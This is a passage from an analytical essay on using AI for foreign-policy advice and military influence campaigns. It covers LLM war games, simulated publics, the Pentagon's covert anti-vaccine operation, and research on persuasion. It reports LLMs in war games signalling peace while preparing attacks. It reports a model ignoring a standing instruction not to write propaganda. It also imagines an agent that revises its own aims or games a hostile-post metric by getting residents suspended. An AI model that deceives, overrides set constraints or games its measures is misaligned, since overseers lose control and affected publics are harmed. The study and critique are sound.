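One weakness of that experiment was its lack of human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine*, published the same year by Lamparth and colleagues, compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive on particular actions and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. This finding is more mixed than the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which describes the LLMs as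 significantly more aggressive than people. The models were also poor at playing different kinds of people, since telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes an LLM will correct a minister's misjudgement of foreigners.

Tests from 2025 found large differences between models. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if they cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. For their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested seven LLMs on more than 400 foreign-policy scenarios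 written by experts. The models differed in how readily they recommended escalation, and they often recommended milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The advice a minister receives could therefore depend on which company supplies the model and which country she represents.

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, then ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a nuclear-armed state and played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers to rank their severity.

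The models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing attacks, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, and under acute pressure they only reduced the level of violence. This finding matters most for choosing aims, because it counts against the hope that a machine, having no pride invested in a policy, would give up a failing aim more readily than a minister.

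Results also differed greatly between games with and without a deadline. Claude won every open-ended game against its rivals but only 33% of those with a time limit, while GPT-5.2 won no open-ended games and 75% of those with a time limit. Payne's totals imply that Claude played only six games of each kind against its rivals, and that GPT-5.2 played four open-ended games and eight with a time limit. If deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as Claude's, in either direction, would still come up about 6% of the time. The effect is plausible but unproven. It would matter near the air base because the lease vote has a date, and the advice might depend on whether an official happened to include that date in the prompt.

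### From a game to a minister's office

War games are good at showing what a model can recommend. If a model proposes a nuclear strike even once, nobody can assume its safety training rules out such proposals. Games also allow a fair comparison between models, because every model can be given the same crisis. They can also show how much a small change in wording affects a model's recommendations.

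They are much worse at showing how often a model would give bad advice in a real office, because the rules of the game affect the answer. In Payne's design, random accidents replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, never a milder one. The models' memories of an opponent's behaviour faded, except for major betrayals. Both features have some basis in reality, but they make conflict more likely. The models also chose their signals and actions separately, which gave them a chance to deceive every turn, so their deception was less spontaneous than Payne suggests.

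Payne also reads some of the behaviour as support for classic theories of nuclear strategy, but the models were probably trained on those theories, or on a great deal written about them, and may simply be imitating them. The models also produced about 780,000 words of reasoning during the games, more than 2,000 a turn, and it is an open question whether this text reflects what led to their choices. A minister who reads a model's persuasive case for the shorter lease would face the same uncertainty about what led to its recommendation.

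The larger gap is between playing a leader and advising one. The designers had already told the players what counted as winning. Rivera and colleagues gave each agent a short account of its country's goals, and they expect real operators to do the same. These experiments therefore test how models pursue aims much more than how they choose them. Nobody appears to have tested the task that supporters have in mind. Such a test would give an LLM and a group of officials the same file on something like the air base, then have judges compare the aims they propose without knowing who wrote them.

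### Do simulated publics answer like real ones?

Predictions of a foreign audience's views are easier to test because surveys record what real people think. Researchers give an LLM a description of a person, such as a 54-year-old nurse who votes conservative, and have it answer a question as that person would. They repeat this for many descriptions and compare the answers with those from a real survey.

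Early results with American survey data were encouraging. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023) reported that GPT-3 came close to reproducing how different groups voted when it was given the backgrounds of real survey participants. But *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee et al., 2024) found that accurate averages can hide other errors. ChatGPT's average ratings of social and political groups were close to those of real Americans, but its simulated respondents agreed with one another more than real people do. The links between their traits and their opinions were often wrong, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

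Too much agreement among the simulated people is a serious fault in a campaign rehearsal. If 60% of a real group opposes the base, an LLM that gives the most likely answer each time will show 100% opposed. The embassy would then give up on the group, even though 40% of its members were on the embassy's side. Adding more simulated people doesn't help, because the same model produces all of them and makes the same mistake each time.

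These tools tend to be less accurate outside the United States, which is where a military would want to use them. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared an LLM's answers with international surveys. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling it to answer as someone from another country moved its answers closer to that country's, but sometimes the new answers reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of the language's speakers. Qu and Wang (2024) tested ChatGPT against the World Values Survey, one of the sources for Huanyu Zhiying, and found that it did best for Western, English-speaking and developed countries, above all the United States. *Vox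 Populi, Vox AI?*, a study of the 2017 German election by von der Heyde and colleagues, found that GPT-3.5 overstated support for the Greens and the Left.

Newer models and better data may narrow the gap. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave an LLM transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them. The model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model got 68% right. But an embassy that could interview 1,000 residents for two hours each could ask them about the lease directly.

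None of this shows how people would react to a message, which is the purpose of a rehearsal. The best evidence that rehearsal could work comes from Hewitt and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), which had GPT-4 predict how much messages and other treatments had changed people's answers in 70 American survey experiments. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. But these were Americans answering questions right after reading something, whereas the embassy wants to know how another country will feel after a year of claims and counterclaims. For now, a simulated public might help a team discard its worst drafts, but it is weak support for giving up one national aim for another.

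### Forecasts and the right to decide

Better models could weaken these objections, but the argument from democratic legitimacy would hold even if a system forecast perfectly. Choosing an aim means ranking the things a country cares about, such as a military base and an ally's goodwill. In a democracy, ministers have the authority to decide that ranking because voters chose the government, parliament can question it, and both can remove it. Accurate forecasting doesn't confer that authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that someone should be in charge because they are an expert. In the lease calculation, a perfect system would supply exact values of *R* and *F*, but the minister would still have to choose *w*.

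A supporter might answer that the machine could estimate *w* too, from surveys of what citizens want. Those surveys would be useful, but they would record the opinions of people who may never have thought about the base and who did not agree that their answers should settle the matter. It is also unclear whom to survey, since the lease affects people in two countries and those who live beside the stream have the most at stake.

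Johnson gives other examples of questions he thinks machines can't answer, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should sue for peace. He is writing about narrow systems trained on fixed data, whereas today's LLMs will answer both questions at length. His point still holds, because the difficulty is who is entitled to answer them. He also doubts that prediction and judgement can stay separate in practice, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour requires.

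Supporters reasonably reply that giving advice is different from having authority. Ministers already take advice on aims from unelected civil servants, generals and think tanks. If an LLM suggests the shorter lease and the minister adopts it after thinking it over, the decision is hers, and parliament can hold her to account for it. On this view, refusing to look at the suggestion would not make her decision more democratic, and it might leave her less well informed.

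The reply works best when the minister can see what the machine left out. Whoever draws up a list of four aims has some power over the outcome, even if somebody else picks from it. Parliament can ask a civil servant who drew up the list why withdrawal was missing. If an LLM drew it up, the official who chose the model and wrote the prompt would have to answer, and might not know why. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that relying on algorithms can undermine the legitimacy of public decisions if people can no longer take part in them or understand them.

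Johnson cites psychological research showing that people are poor at setting objectives, which supports the case for letting machines help. But he adds a point that opponents can use, that people are also inclined to obey experts and may come to treat an AI system as one. Rivera and colleagues also worry that leaders might carry out a system's proposals with little thought, which would in effect leave the system in charge. A minister could guard against this by writing down her own aims before she sees the machine's.

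That precaution doesn't help if the system revises the aims by itself. Until the minister learns of the change, the embassy is working toward a result that no authorized person has chosen.

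## The view that such systems should be confined or not built

Critics would confine machine learning to a few narrow uses in this field, or have governments not build such systems at all. Supporters of analyst tools, automated replies and machine-suggested aims all rely on people to keep the aims acceptable, and critics doubt that people will. Their best evidence is the US military's online conduct when people chose every aim themselves.

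### The same tool on both sides

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it is a misrepresentation to present generative and agentic AI as merely a defence against adversaries who use it. She argued that offensive and defensive uses are "two sides of the same coin", so a military with the technology can use it exactly as its adversaries do. In the air base case, the embassy or the rival could use the same software to group residents by what outrages them and write to each one, changing only the instructions.

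This argument is about what the tools can do, so law and intent can still separate one user from another. It applies to some tools more than others. A program that writes persuasive messages is directly useful to an attacker. A coordination detector is less directly useful, although the rival could use one to check whether its own 400 accounts look suspicious, and a repressive government could use one to find protest organisers. But if both sides have the same software, protection has to come from the people who instruct it, so their past conduct is important evidence.

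Khlaaf also considers agents unsafe because they make errors and, as researchers have shown, are easy for an attacker to divert. A unit using one might therefore publish material it never intended to. An embassy's agent would be especially exposed to such attacks because it would spend all day reading the rival's text.

Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, expects automated influence campaigns to work poorly. He told The Intercept that AI tends to make them "stupider, not more effective", and that Russia's automated programme is not very good. He also fears that planners who know little about a country will rely on an LLM whose answers match what they want to hear. For example, a commander might ask why residents have been misled about a fuel leak and get a fluent answer without any check on whether they were misled.

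Brooking offered no measurements, and he spoke in 2025, before the agent-run campaigns of 2026. The Intercept also cites a 2024 *PNAS Nexus* study in which text from language models was nearly as persuasive to Americans as real foreign propaganda. His claim about quality is therefore doubtful, and better models may weaken it further. His worry about flattery is harder to dismiss, since a model that writes better could make a planner's mistake sound more convincing.

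Khlaaf fears a powerful tool and Brooking expects a poor one, but both critics can be right if a campaign can do harm without persuading many people.

### The Central Command network

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave part of the data to researchers at Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. According to the researchers' report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), some of the Twitter accounts openly belonged to a US military messaging programme. The others, together with 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts, had run covert campaigns for almost five years in Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arab Middle East.

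The operators created fake people with computer-generated faces and set up sham news outlets. Their posts praised American aid and attacked Russia, China and Iran, and some linked to real outlets such as Voice of America. Others spread wild rumours, including one that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Some of the posting was probably automated, since accounts in three of the four regional groups almost always posted in the first second of a minute.

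The tweets drew little response, averaging 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets each, and only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers. One of the few successes was a video about a farmer growing fruit in the Uzbek desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data had openly declared their connection to the US military. They may have had longer to build an audience, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but it does suggest that disguise brought little benefit.

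Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory did not say who ran the covert accounts. Three months later, Meta (2022) linked the accounts to "individuals associated with the US military". Infotel's *The Pentagon opens a large-scale investigation of covert psychological operations*, which carries a Washington Post report, adds that officials were looking closely at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. Nobody has publicly named the official who approved the network or its aims. In late 2019, Congress gave the military more room for such work through Section 1631, which confirmed that the armed forces may run covert psychological operations. Officials recalled that commanders and contractors were eager to use the provision.

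Some military accounts seem to have gone from open to covert. According to the Daily Dot, a Central Command official asked Twitter in 2017 to whitelist a group of Arabic-language accounts that the command used to spread its messages. One of them later deleted the statement that it was linked to the command, took on a fake face and called itself an unbiased news source. In *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign*, Fang used Twitter's emails to document the company's help.

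In September 2022, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, ordered military commands to account for their online psychological operations. The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare* notes that no American law forbids fictitious accounts, although Pentagon policy discourages false information. DiResta and Perrino (2022) concluded in *U.S. Influence Operations* that the United States had risked its credibility for almost no benefit. They want the country to expose other states' networks and make its own case openly.

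The practice changed but did not end. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) traces seven news sites that appear to be linked to the Pentagon, the earliest of which date from 2023. The sites buy advertising to spread their articles and don't seem to use fake personas. One of them, Entorno Diario, got more than 56 million views from 227 tweets aimed at Latin America, or about 247,000 each. Its English-language account posted similar material, apparently without paid promotion, and averaged 18 views per tweet. The contrast suggests that the reach came from paid promotion and did not require sophisticated automation, though views don't show that anyone changed their mind.

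Entorno Diario also shows that a ban on false statements would rule out little. DiResta checked 42 of its articles and found one major factual error. But about 70% of the 553 articles she recovered mentioned China, and none appeared to show Chinese involvement in the region favourably. When readers asked Grok, the chatbot on X, whether posts were true, it assessed the individual claims but never mentioned, in the replies she reviewed, that the US government was paying for the site. It is still not known who approved these sites.

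### The campaign against China's vaccine

The second case began as an effort to counter Chinese influence. In March 2020, Chinese officials suggested without evidence that an American service member had brought the coronavirus to Wuhan, or that it came from a US Army laboratory. Chinese intelligence officers spread the laboratory story through fake accounts. China was also offering masks and vaccines to poorer countries, and American commanders feared that it would gain influence in Southeast Asia.

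According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors in Washington to let him fight back. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear. The Pentagon used to need an embassy's approval for psychological operations in peacetime, so their objections might once have stopped the plan. But in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when they acted against China or Russia. Reuters does not say who gave the final approval. Its sources describe Braga as the instigator and say that senior officers at Central Command started their own version.

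Soldiers and contractors in Tampa, Florida, ran the US military's fake accounts. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," a senior officer told Reuters. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the Philippine operation. They posed as Filipinos, used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus", and called Chinese masks and vaccines fake. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military played on fears that the vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac, which made the main Chinese vaccine, has said its product contained none, and the World Health Organization approved the vaccine.

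The accounts had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated. That figure is weak evidence of the campaign's effect, because Sinovac had been available there only since March and an earlier scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary of vaccines. Still, a small audience would not excuse the campaign, since even a few readers who refused a vaccine because of it could have died.

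Facebook executives warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that they had easily identified its accounts. The military promised to stop its Covid propaganda but continued it. The National Security Council ordered an end to it in spring 2021, but some deceptive messages continued into that summer.

The Pentagon later cancelled parts of Esper's order. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the target country, and the rules restrict psychological operations aimed at broad populations. Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) describes a document in which the Pentagon admitted to Manila that it had questioned Sinovac's safety. In public, a spokesman denied that the military was responsible for the posts Reuters had cited, and wouldn't say whether contractors were. Internal auditors criticised the main contractor, General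 Dynamics IT, for hiding the accounts badly. The firm won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue such work, and DiResta found that the company was buying adverts for the newer sites.

### Aims that people chose

Officers, not software, decided to frighten people away from a vaccine, under an order from the defence secretary and over the objections of diplomats who knew the region. At first they reasonably wanted to answer false claims about the virus, but within months they were discrediting medical aid. The later Pentagon review also found social and political messages that a senior official called "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military objective. Critics consider this enough to show that human-set aims are a weak safeguard.

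The evidence is limited because the two cases overlap. Reuters reports that the Stanford researchers had flagged some of the same accounts. Defenders can also say that the fault lay in secrecy and poor oversight, and that the Pentagon has since tightened its rules. Critics can answer that automation would remove much of what limited the damage. The accounts were clumsy enough for Facebook to spot, and enough people worked on the campaign for reporters to find some who would talk. A system that ran 30,000 better-disguised accounts with a tenth of the staff would have fewer potential witnesses. The Special Operations Command's request for agents that suppress dissenting arguments also came a year after the Pentagon told Reuters about its new restrictions.

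Many critics would still allow some uses. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he wouldn't worry much if software misled foreign soldiers about the time of a raid. He worries more as the audience widens. Wright would keep offensive capabilities fairly small and mostly reserve them for escalation or war, because every bureaucracy tends to expand its role and the tools could be used against the public at home. He prefers safer measures, such as protecting the personal data of soldiers and their families.

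Wright also adapts six ethical guidelines from David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. They require, among other things, methods proportionate to the threat, a reasonable prospect of success, and a judgement that the damage would be acceptable if the operation became public. The vaccine campaign fails on proportion, and an operation that gets one retweet per 50 tweets has a poor prospect of success. The guidelines would have ruled out both operations without any reference to AI. In 2020, however, the people applying them would have been much the same people who overruled the diplomats.

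### Free speech and detection

Other critics object to software that only finds campaigns. The Media Research Center (MRC), an American campaign group, lists DARPA's INCAS programme among 57 "censorship initiatives" under the Biden administration. MRC's *Initiative #10* calls the programme a censorship algorithm. MRC claims that DARPA obtained Twitter data to build it and that two Army commands then used it in a NATO campaign to censor posts.

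Parts of this are accurate. INCAS did try to infer people's values, and Kettler confirmed to The Washington Times (2021) that there was an agreement with Twitter. But MRC's entry doesn't identify any post removed because of INCAS. DARPA (2020) planned to test the tools on public data about possible adversary campaigns "in non-U.S. populations", and its documents describe a research programme for analysts, with no function for deleting posts. The documents can't confirm or rule out MRC's claim about the Army commands, because agencies that took over the tools could use them for other purposes. Kettler said these could include stopping content from going viral.

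A narrower but stronger objection than MRC's is that a detector has to process everyone's posts to find the fake accounts, and people may speak less freely if they think a military agency is keeping a list. Kettler acknowledged that INCAS might inadvertently collect information on Americans, and said there were procedures for handling it. RIO gave at least one real American a high score.

Foreign and domestic speech are hard to separate online because citizens and foreign operators repeat each other's stories, and account holders can lie about their location. American safeguards depend on the distinction. Laws and Pentagon policy generally forbid military propaganda that targets Americans, according to The Intercept, and Reuters found no evidence that the vaccine campaign targeted them. But a ban on targeting can't stop Americans from coming across a post meant for someone else. DiResta and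 Perrino found that one overt military outlet had blocked its Facebook page to users in the United States, but anyone abroad could still copy its articles.

Wright also wants to keep the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the armed forces to enforce the law at home, and the oversight of intelligence agencies. He accepts that these safeguards leave gaps when a threat crosses the border, and wants agencies to coordinate better to cover them. None of these rules does much for the residents' association near the air base, because its members are foreigners under American law and a ban on targeting Americans doesn't protect them.

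France places its limits on VIGINUM, the agency that detects foreign influence campaigns. All of VIGINUM's work is restricted to open sources and foreign actors, whereas each American agency that adopted DARPA's tools would use them under its own powers. The French limits can change too, as they did when the government let VIGINUM collect data from smaller platforms.

### Campaigns that nobody sees

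Defenders of such systems mainly reply that foreign campaigns will go unnoticed without them. Kettler said in DARPA (2021) that the United States faced a "continual war of weaponized influence narratives" and that its analysts needed automated help to detect adversaries' campaigns. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads the Special Operations Command, has since warned that fake voices and faces can fool professionals, and said that pranksters have targeted his headquarters with AI.

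Meanwhile, several US federal offices that tracked foreign influence closed in 2025. RBC-Ukraine, citing Defense One, reports that monitoring has also weakened at the FBI and at USAID, the foreign aid agency. Former State Department officials blame changed political priorities in Washington, and complain that the big platforms now reveal less about how they moderate content. People who share MRC's view would presumably count much of this as a gain for free speech. The harm from weaker monitoring is hard to measure, because undetected campaigns can't be counted.

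The American cases support the defenders in one respect, because the Pentagon's campaigns would also have been harder to expose without detection software. Meta's automated systems had disabled some of the covert military accounts before its investigators began work, and X removed the Philippine accounts after its activity data showed a coordinated bot network. But the software belonged to companies, and academics and journalists made the findings public. The cases are therefore a good argument for keeping detectors outside the armed forces, but do less to justify giving them to the military.

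## Whether aims can be kept apart from means

In the American cases that critics cite, people chose bad aims. People could also choose a good aim and lose control of it once software starts to pursue it. Those who favour wider use of machines disagree about how much work to give them, but they all assume that people can set the aim and delegate the rest.

### The case for the division

Governments routinely separate aims from means. A minister may decide to keep an air base and leave the campaign's stories to a commander, who leaves the photographs to an advertising agency. Nobody thinks the agency then controls foreign policy, and defenders of the division can argue that the same would be true of software used to carry out the minister's aims.

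Separating aims from means is also practical. Aims change slowly and need the authority of an elected government. Choices of audience and timing, which Yayboke would give partly to agents, depend on local detail and can change by the hour. If the minister continues to set the aims, parliament knows whom to question about them.

However, a human subordinate knows a lot that nobody wrote down. The commander understands that frightening the residents into silence would be a failure, even if the order mentioned only hostile posts, and he would call the minister before trying it. Software has only its instructions and whatever it learned in training, so the argument depends on how much of the minister's purpose these include.

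LLMs have narrowed this gap. Older software needed a numerical target, whereas an LLM can start from a sentence such as "keep the host country's public on our side" and will often interpret it sensibly. But it still needs a way to score results before it can compare plans or learn from earlier replies. The agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation boosted each other's successful posts, and somebody has to decide what counts as success. If the officers don't, the model's interpretation of the sentence will determine part of the aim.

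### Turning the aim into a number

Suppose the commander is considering two responses to the fuel-leak story. Under the reply plan, agents answer every critical post from a resident within a minute and keep replying for as long as the resident does. Under the clean-up plan, the base publishes water tests and holds public meetings, and its staff answer only direct questions. The figures in the table are invented.

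| Measure | Before | Reply plan | Clean-up plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts per week | 10,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | Reply |
| Favourable replies per week | 500 | 2,000 | 900 | Reply |
| Residents who trust the base, in a survey three months later | 45% | 38% | 52% | Clean-up |

The reply plan reduces hostile posts because many residents stop complaining when every complaint starts an argument. Some end the exchange with a polite "thanks, I didn't know that", which counts as a favourable reply, and then tell the pollster that they trust the base less than before. The clean-up plan gives residents more to write about, since the tests confirm the pollution, but they can see that somebody is dealing with it. The reply plan therefore looks better on the two quick measures, hostile posts and favourable replies, but does worse on trust.

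Each measure fits some version of the aim. A minister who only needs a quiet month before the lease vote might accept the loss of trust, while one who wants the base to stay for another 30 years could not. The choice between measures is therefore political, even if it looks technical. A contractor might make it without noticing, by using whatever the platform already counts. RIO's impact score, for example, counts tweets.

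Combining the measures with weights, as in the lease calculation, doesn't avoid the problem. Let *H* be the percentage fall in hostile posts, *T* the change in trust in percentage points, and *a* the weight on *H*, from 0 to 1. The combined score is

$$S = aH + (1-a)T$$

If *a* is the weight given to reducing posts and $1-a$ the weight given to trust, the reply plan scores $40a - 7(1-a)$ and the clean-up plan scores $10a + 7(1-a)$. The reply plan therefore scores higher whenever *a* is above about 0.32, so an engineer who weights both measures equally to be neutral has chosen the reply plan. The result also depends on the units, because a 40% fall in posts counts for more than a loss of seven points of trust when the two are weighted equally.

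### What constraints can and can't do

Defenders of the division would add constraints. Suppose the commander sensibly limits agents to writing to each resident once a week. The reply plan then reduces hostile posts only to 9,300 and raises favourable replies only to 700, so the clean-up plan now wins on both quick measures as well, and the commander has not had to add a new measure.

But the rule forbids only a method that somebody foresaw. If the system still has to reduce hostile posts and may look for new methods, it could start reporting residents to the platform. Members of the residents' association often break the platform's spam rules by posting the same link many times, so the complaints would respect the ban on false statements. They would also respect the limit on messages, because no resident would receive one. Hostile posts might fall to 4,000, but trust could fall to 25% once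 residents learn who had their accounts suspended. The commander could then forbid complaints too, and the system might steer the discussion into private groups, where nobody counts the posts.

No list of forbidden methods can be complete, because the number of possible methods has no limit. The commander could forbid a result instead, such as trust falling below 45%. This would cover methods nobody has thought of, but the embassy could not enforce it without the slow survey that the count of hostile posts was supposed to replace.

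The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Searching through more plans makes this worse. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. If a system tries thousands of plans and keeps the one with the best score, on average half of that plan's lead over the average plan will come from error. This case is fairly harmless, since the chosen plan is still better than average. The complaints to the platform are worse because they raise the score by damaging what it is meant to measure. Similarly, the Pentagon's campaign against China's vaccine might have scored well on a measure of distrust towards China, but that measure would not have counted people who refused the vaccine and died.

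Software may also violate a constraint that its owners did think of. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) gave GPT-4o a standing instruction not to produce propaganda, then asked it to write some. Their classifier labelled 99% of the resulting articles as propaganda, the same share as without the instruction. They also retrained a different model, Llama 3.1, on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable articles, which worked much better. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow instructions more reliably. The classifier only approximates human judgement, although it agreed closely with three human annotators on a sample of Llama's articles.

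### Why the best measure is rarely available

Of the three measures, the trust survey comes closest to measuring what the minister wants, but it is slow and imprecise. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in trust from 45% to 47%, pollsters would need to question about 9,700 people before the campaign and as many again afterwards. Even then, unrelated events could have caused the difference, so the embassy would also need to compare the results with those from a similar district where it had not tried to answer the story.

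Posts and replies are easy to count, but the rival can manufacture them. Meta (2026) describes an Israeli influence-for-hire network whose automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments on its main accounts' posts. The operators called this method "Mother-Child" and used it to make the posts look popular so that the platform would show them to more people.

Some campaigns aim to distort perceptions of public opinion. The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* reports that the Iranian accounts removed in 2026 were meant to sway how journalists and politicians judged public opinion. The rival could mislead the embassy's agents in the same way without persuading any residents.

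Surveys can also be manipulated. According to Meta, the Russian state-linked organisation ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm ran opinion polls alongside their messaging in Moldova, the United States and elsewhere. Many of the questions were leading, and the operators advertised the answers as trustworthy statistics. In the United States they promoted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, while distributing surveys that asked whether Americans viewed him positively. They apparently wanted to measure attitudes as well as clicks, but a poll made up of leading questions gives poor information to the people who run it as well as to the public.

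### Reach, persuasion and effect

Much confusion about whether influence campaigns work comes from mixing up three results. Reach is how many people see a message or pass it on. Persuasion in a trial is the difference in opinion between people randomly assigned to receive a message and people who did not receive it. An effect in the field is a change a campaign causes in what people think or do in ordinary life. Lukasz Olejnik makes a similar separation in IO Factory, his simulation of autonomous campaigns. A defender can check separately whether a countermeasure changed a campaign's visibility, people's exposure to it, or its progress towards its intended effect.

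Investigators mostly report how far influence campaigns spread. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), in May 2024 OpenAI rated five state-backed or commercial operations that had used its tools, and none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Most of the scale measures whether a story moves between communities and platforms and then into the news. Only the top level requires a consequence such as a policy response or a call for violence.

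Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, measured reach more carefully. They reconstructed how tweets about the 2019 British election had spread from user to user, and counted the ordinary accounts that had retweeted directly from coordinated ones. They then calculated the highest count that the same number of accounts could have achieved from any positions in the same chain of retweets:

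$$\rho = \frac{\text{observed influence}}{\text{best possible influence}}$$

If five coordinated accounts passed a tweet on to 20 ordinary ones, and five ideally placed accounts would have passed it on to 200, ρ is 0.1. Across 4,116 chains, ρ was high mainly in small ones, and it settled at around 0.1 in larger chains with more coordinated accounts. In those larger chains, the coordinated accounts achieved around 10% of the spread that the same number of ideally placed accounts would have achieved, which doesn't mean they caused 10% of the total spread.

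The results changed when the team simulated how messages would spread from campaigns that Twitter had tied to states. In the simulation, each campaign account starts with a message, and every account that receives it has one chance, with a 30% probability, to pass it to each of its contacts. The team compared each campaign's spread with that of the same number of accounts at the core of the network. Most Iranian campaigns and one from Ecuador did better than this benchmark, while Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally did worse. The number of accounts in a campaign had no clear relation to its success (a correlation of 0.14, well within what chance would produce), so the accounts' position in the network may matter more than their number.

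These simulations show the campaigns' potential reach, but not how many people they actually reached. The comparison accounts were also users who had posted the same hashtags at the same time, so a campaign could be central to this small conversation and invisible to everyone else. Di Marco and colleagues could not tell whether the coordinated accounts in the British data were fake, so some may have been party activists. They suggest that this, or a weak campaign, may explain the low scores there.

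LLMs look much more capable in trials. Jose and colleagues report that in the 2024 *PNAS Nexus* study by Goldstein and colleagues, which counts against Brooking's doubts about quality, 43.5% of people who read propaganda written by GPT-3 agreed with its claim, against 24.4% of those who had read nothing. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts it had no clear advantage.

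Hackenburg and colleagues ran a far larger test, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 models. Personalisation mattered less than in Salvi's debates. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate, although nobody had asked for that. This is the best experimental support for the worry about proxy measures, since selecting for persuasiveness reduced accuracy, which the operator would presumably also care about.

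*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than ratings on an opinion scale because they cost people money, and this result makes it hard to maintain that LLMs are unpersuasive. But giving to a charity once is easier than changing one's mind about a foreign base, and an embassy also has to find people willing to talk to it.

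Evidence from the field is older and much less dramatic. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans during the 2016 election to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and strong Republicans saw the most. Posts from American politicians and news media far outnumbered the Russian ones. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. Bail and colleagues (2020) similarly found that, among 1,239 Twitter users in late 2017, contact with the agency's accounts did not substantially change any of six political attitudes and behaviours over a month.

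Neither study was a randomised experiment, and neither could rule out small effects or effects on other platforms. Both describe campaigns run by people, years before LLMs could hold a conversation. Still, their findings conflict with those of the trials less than they seem to, because a trial gives the message to a random selection of people, some of whom are undecided, while the Russian posts mostly went to people who already agreed with them.

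Some invented numbers show how much can be lost between a trial and the field. Suppose a conversation with an agent moves opinion on the base by ten points in a trial. If 5% of the public come across the agents, a tenth of those start a conversation and half of the effect lasts until the vote, opinion in the country as a whole moves by

$$0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.025 \text{ points}$$

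That is 250 people in a population of a million. Better persuasion would increase only the last factor, but agents that contact far more people could increase the first two, so we can't determine from the 2016 results what an automated campaign would achieve now.

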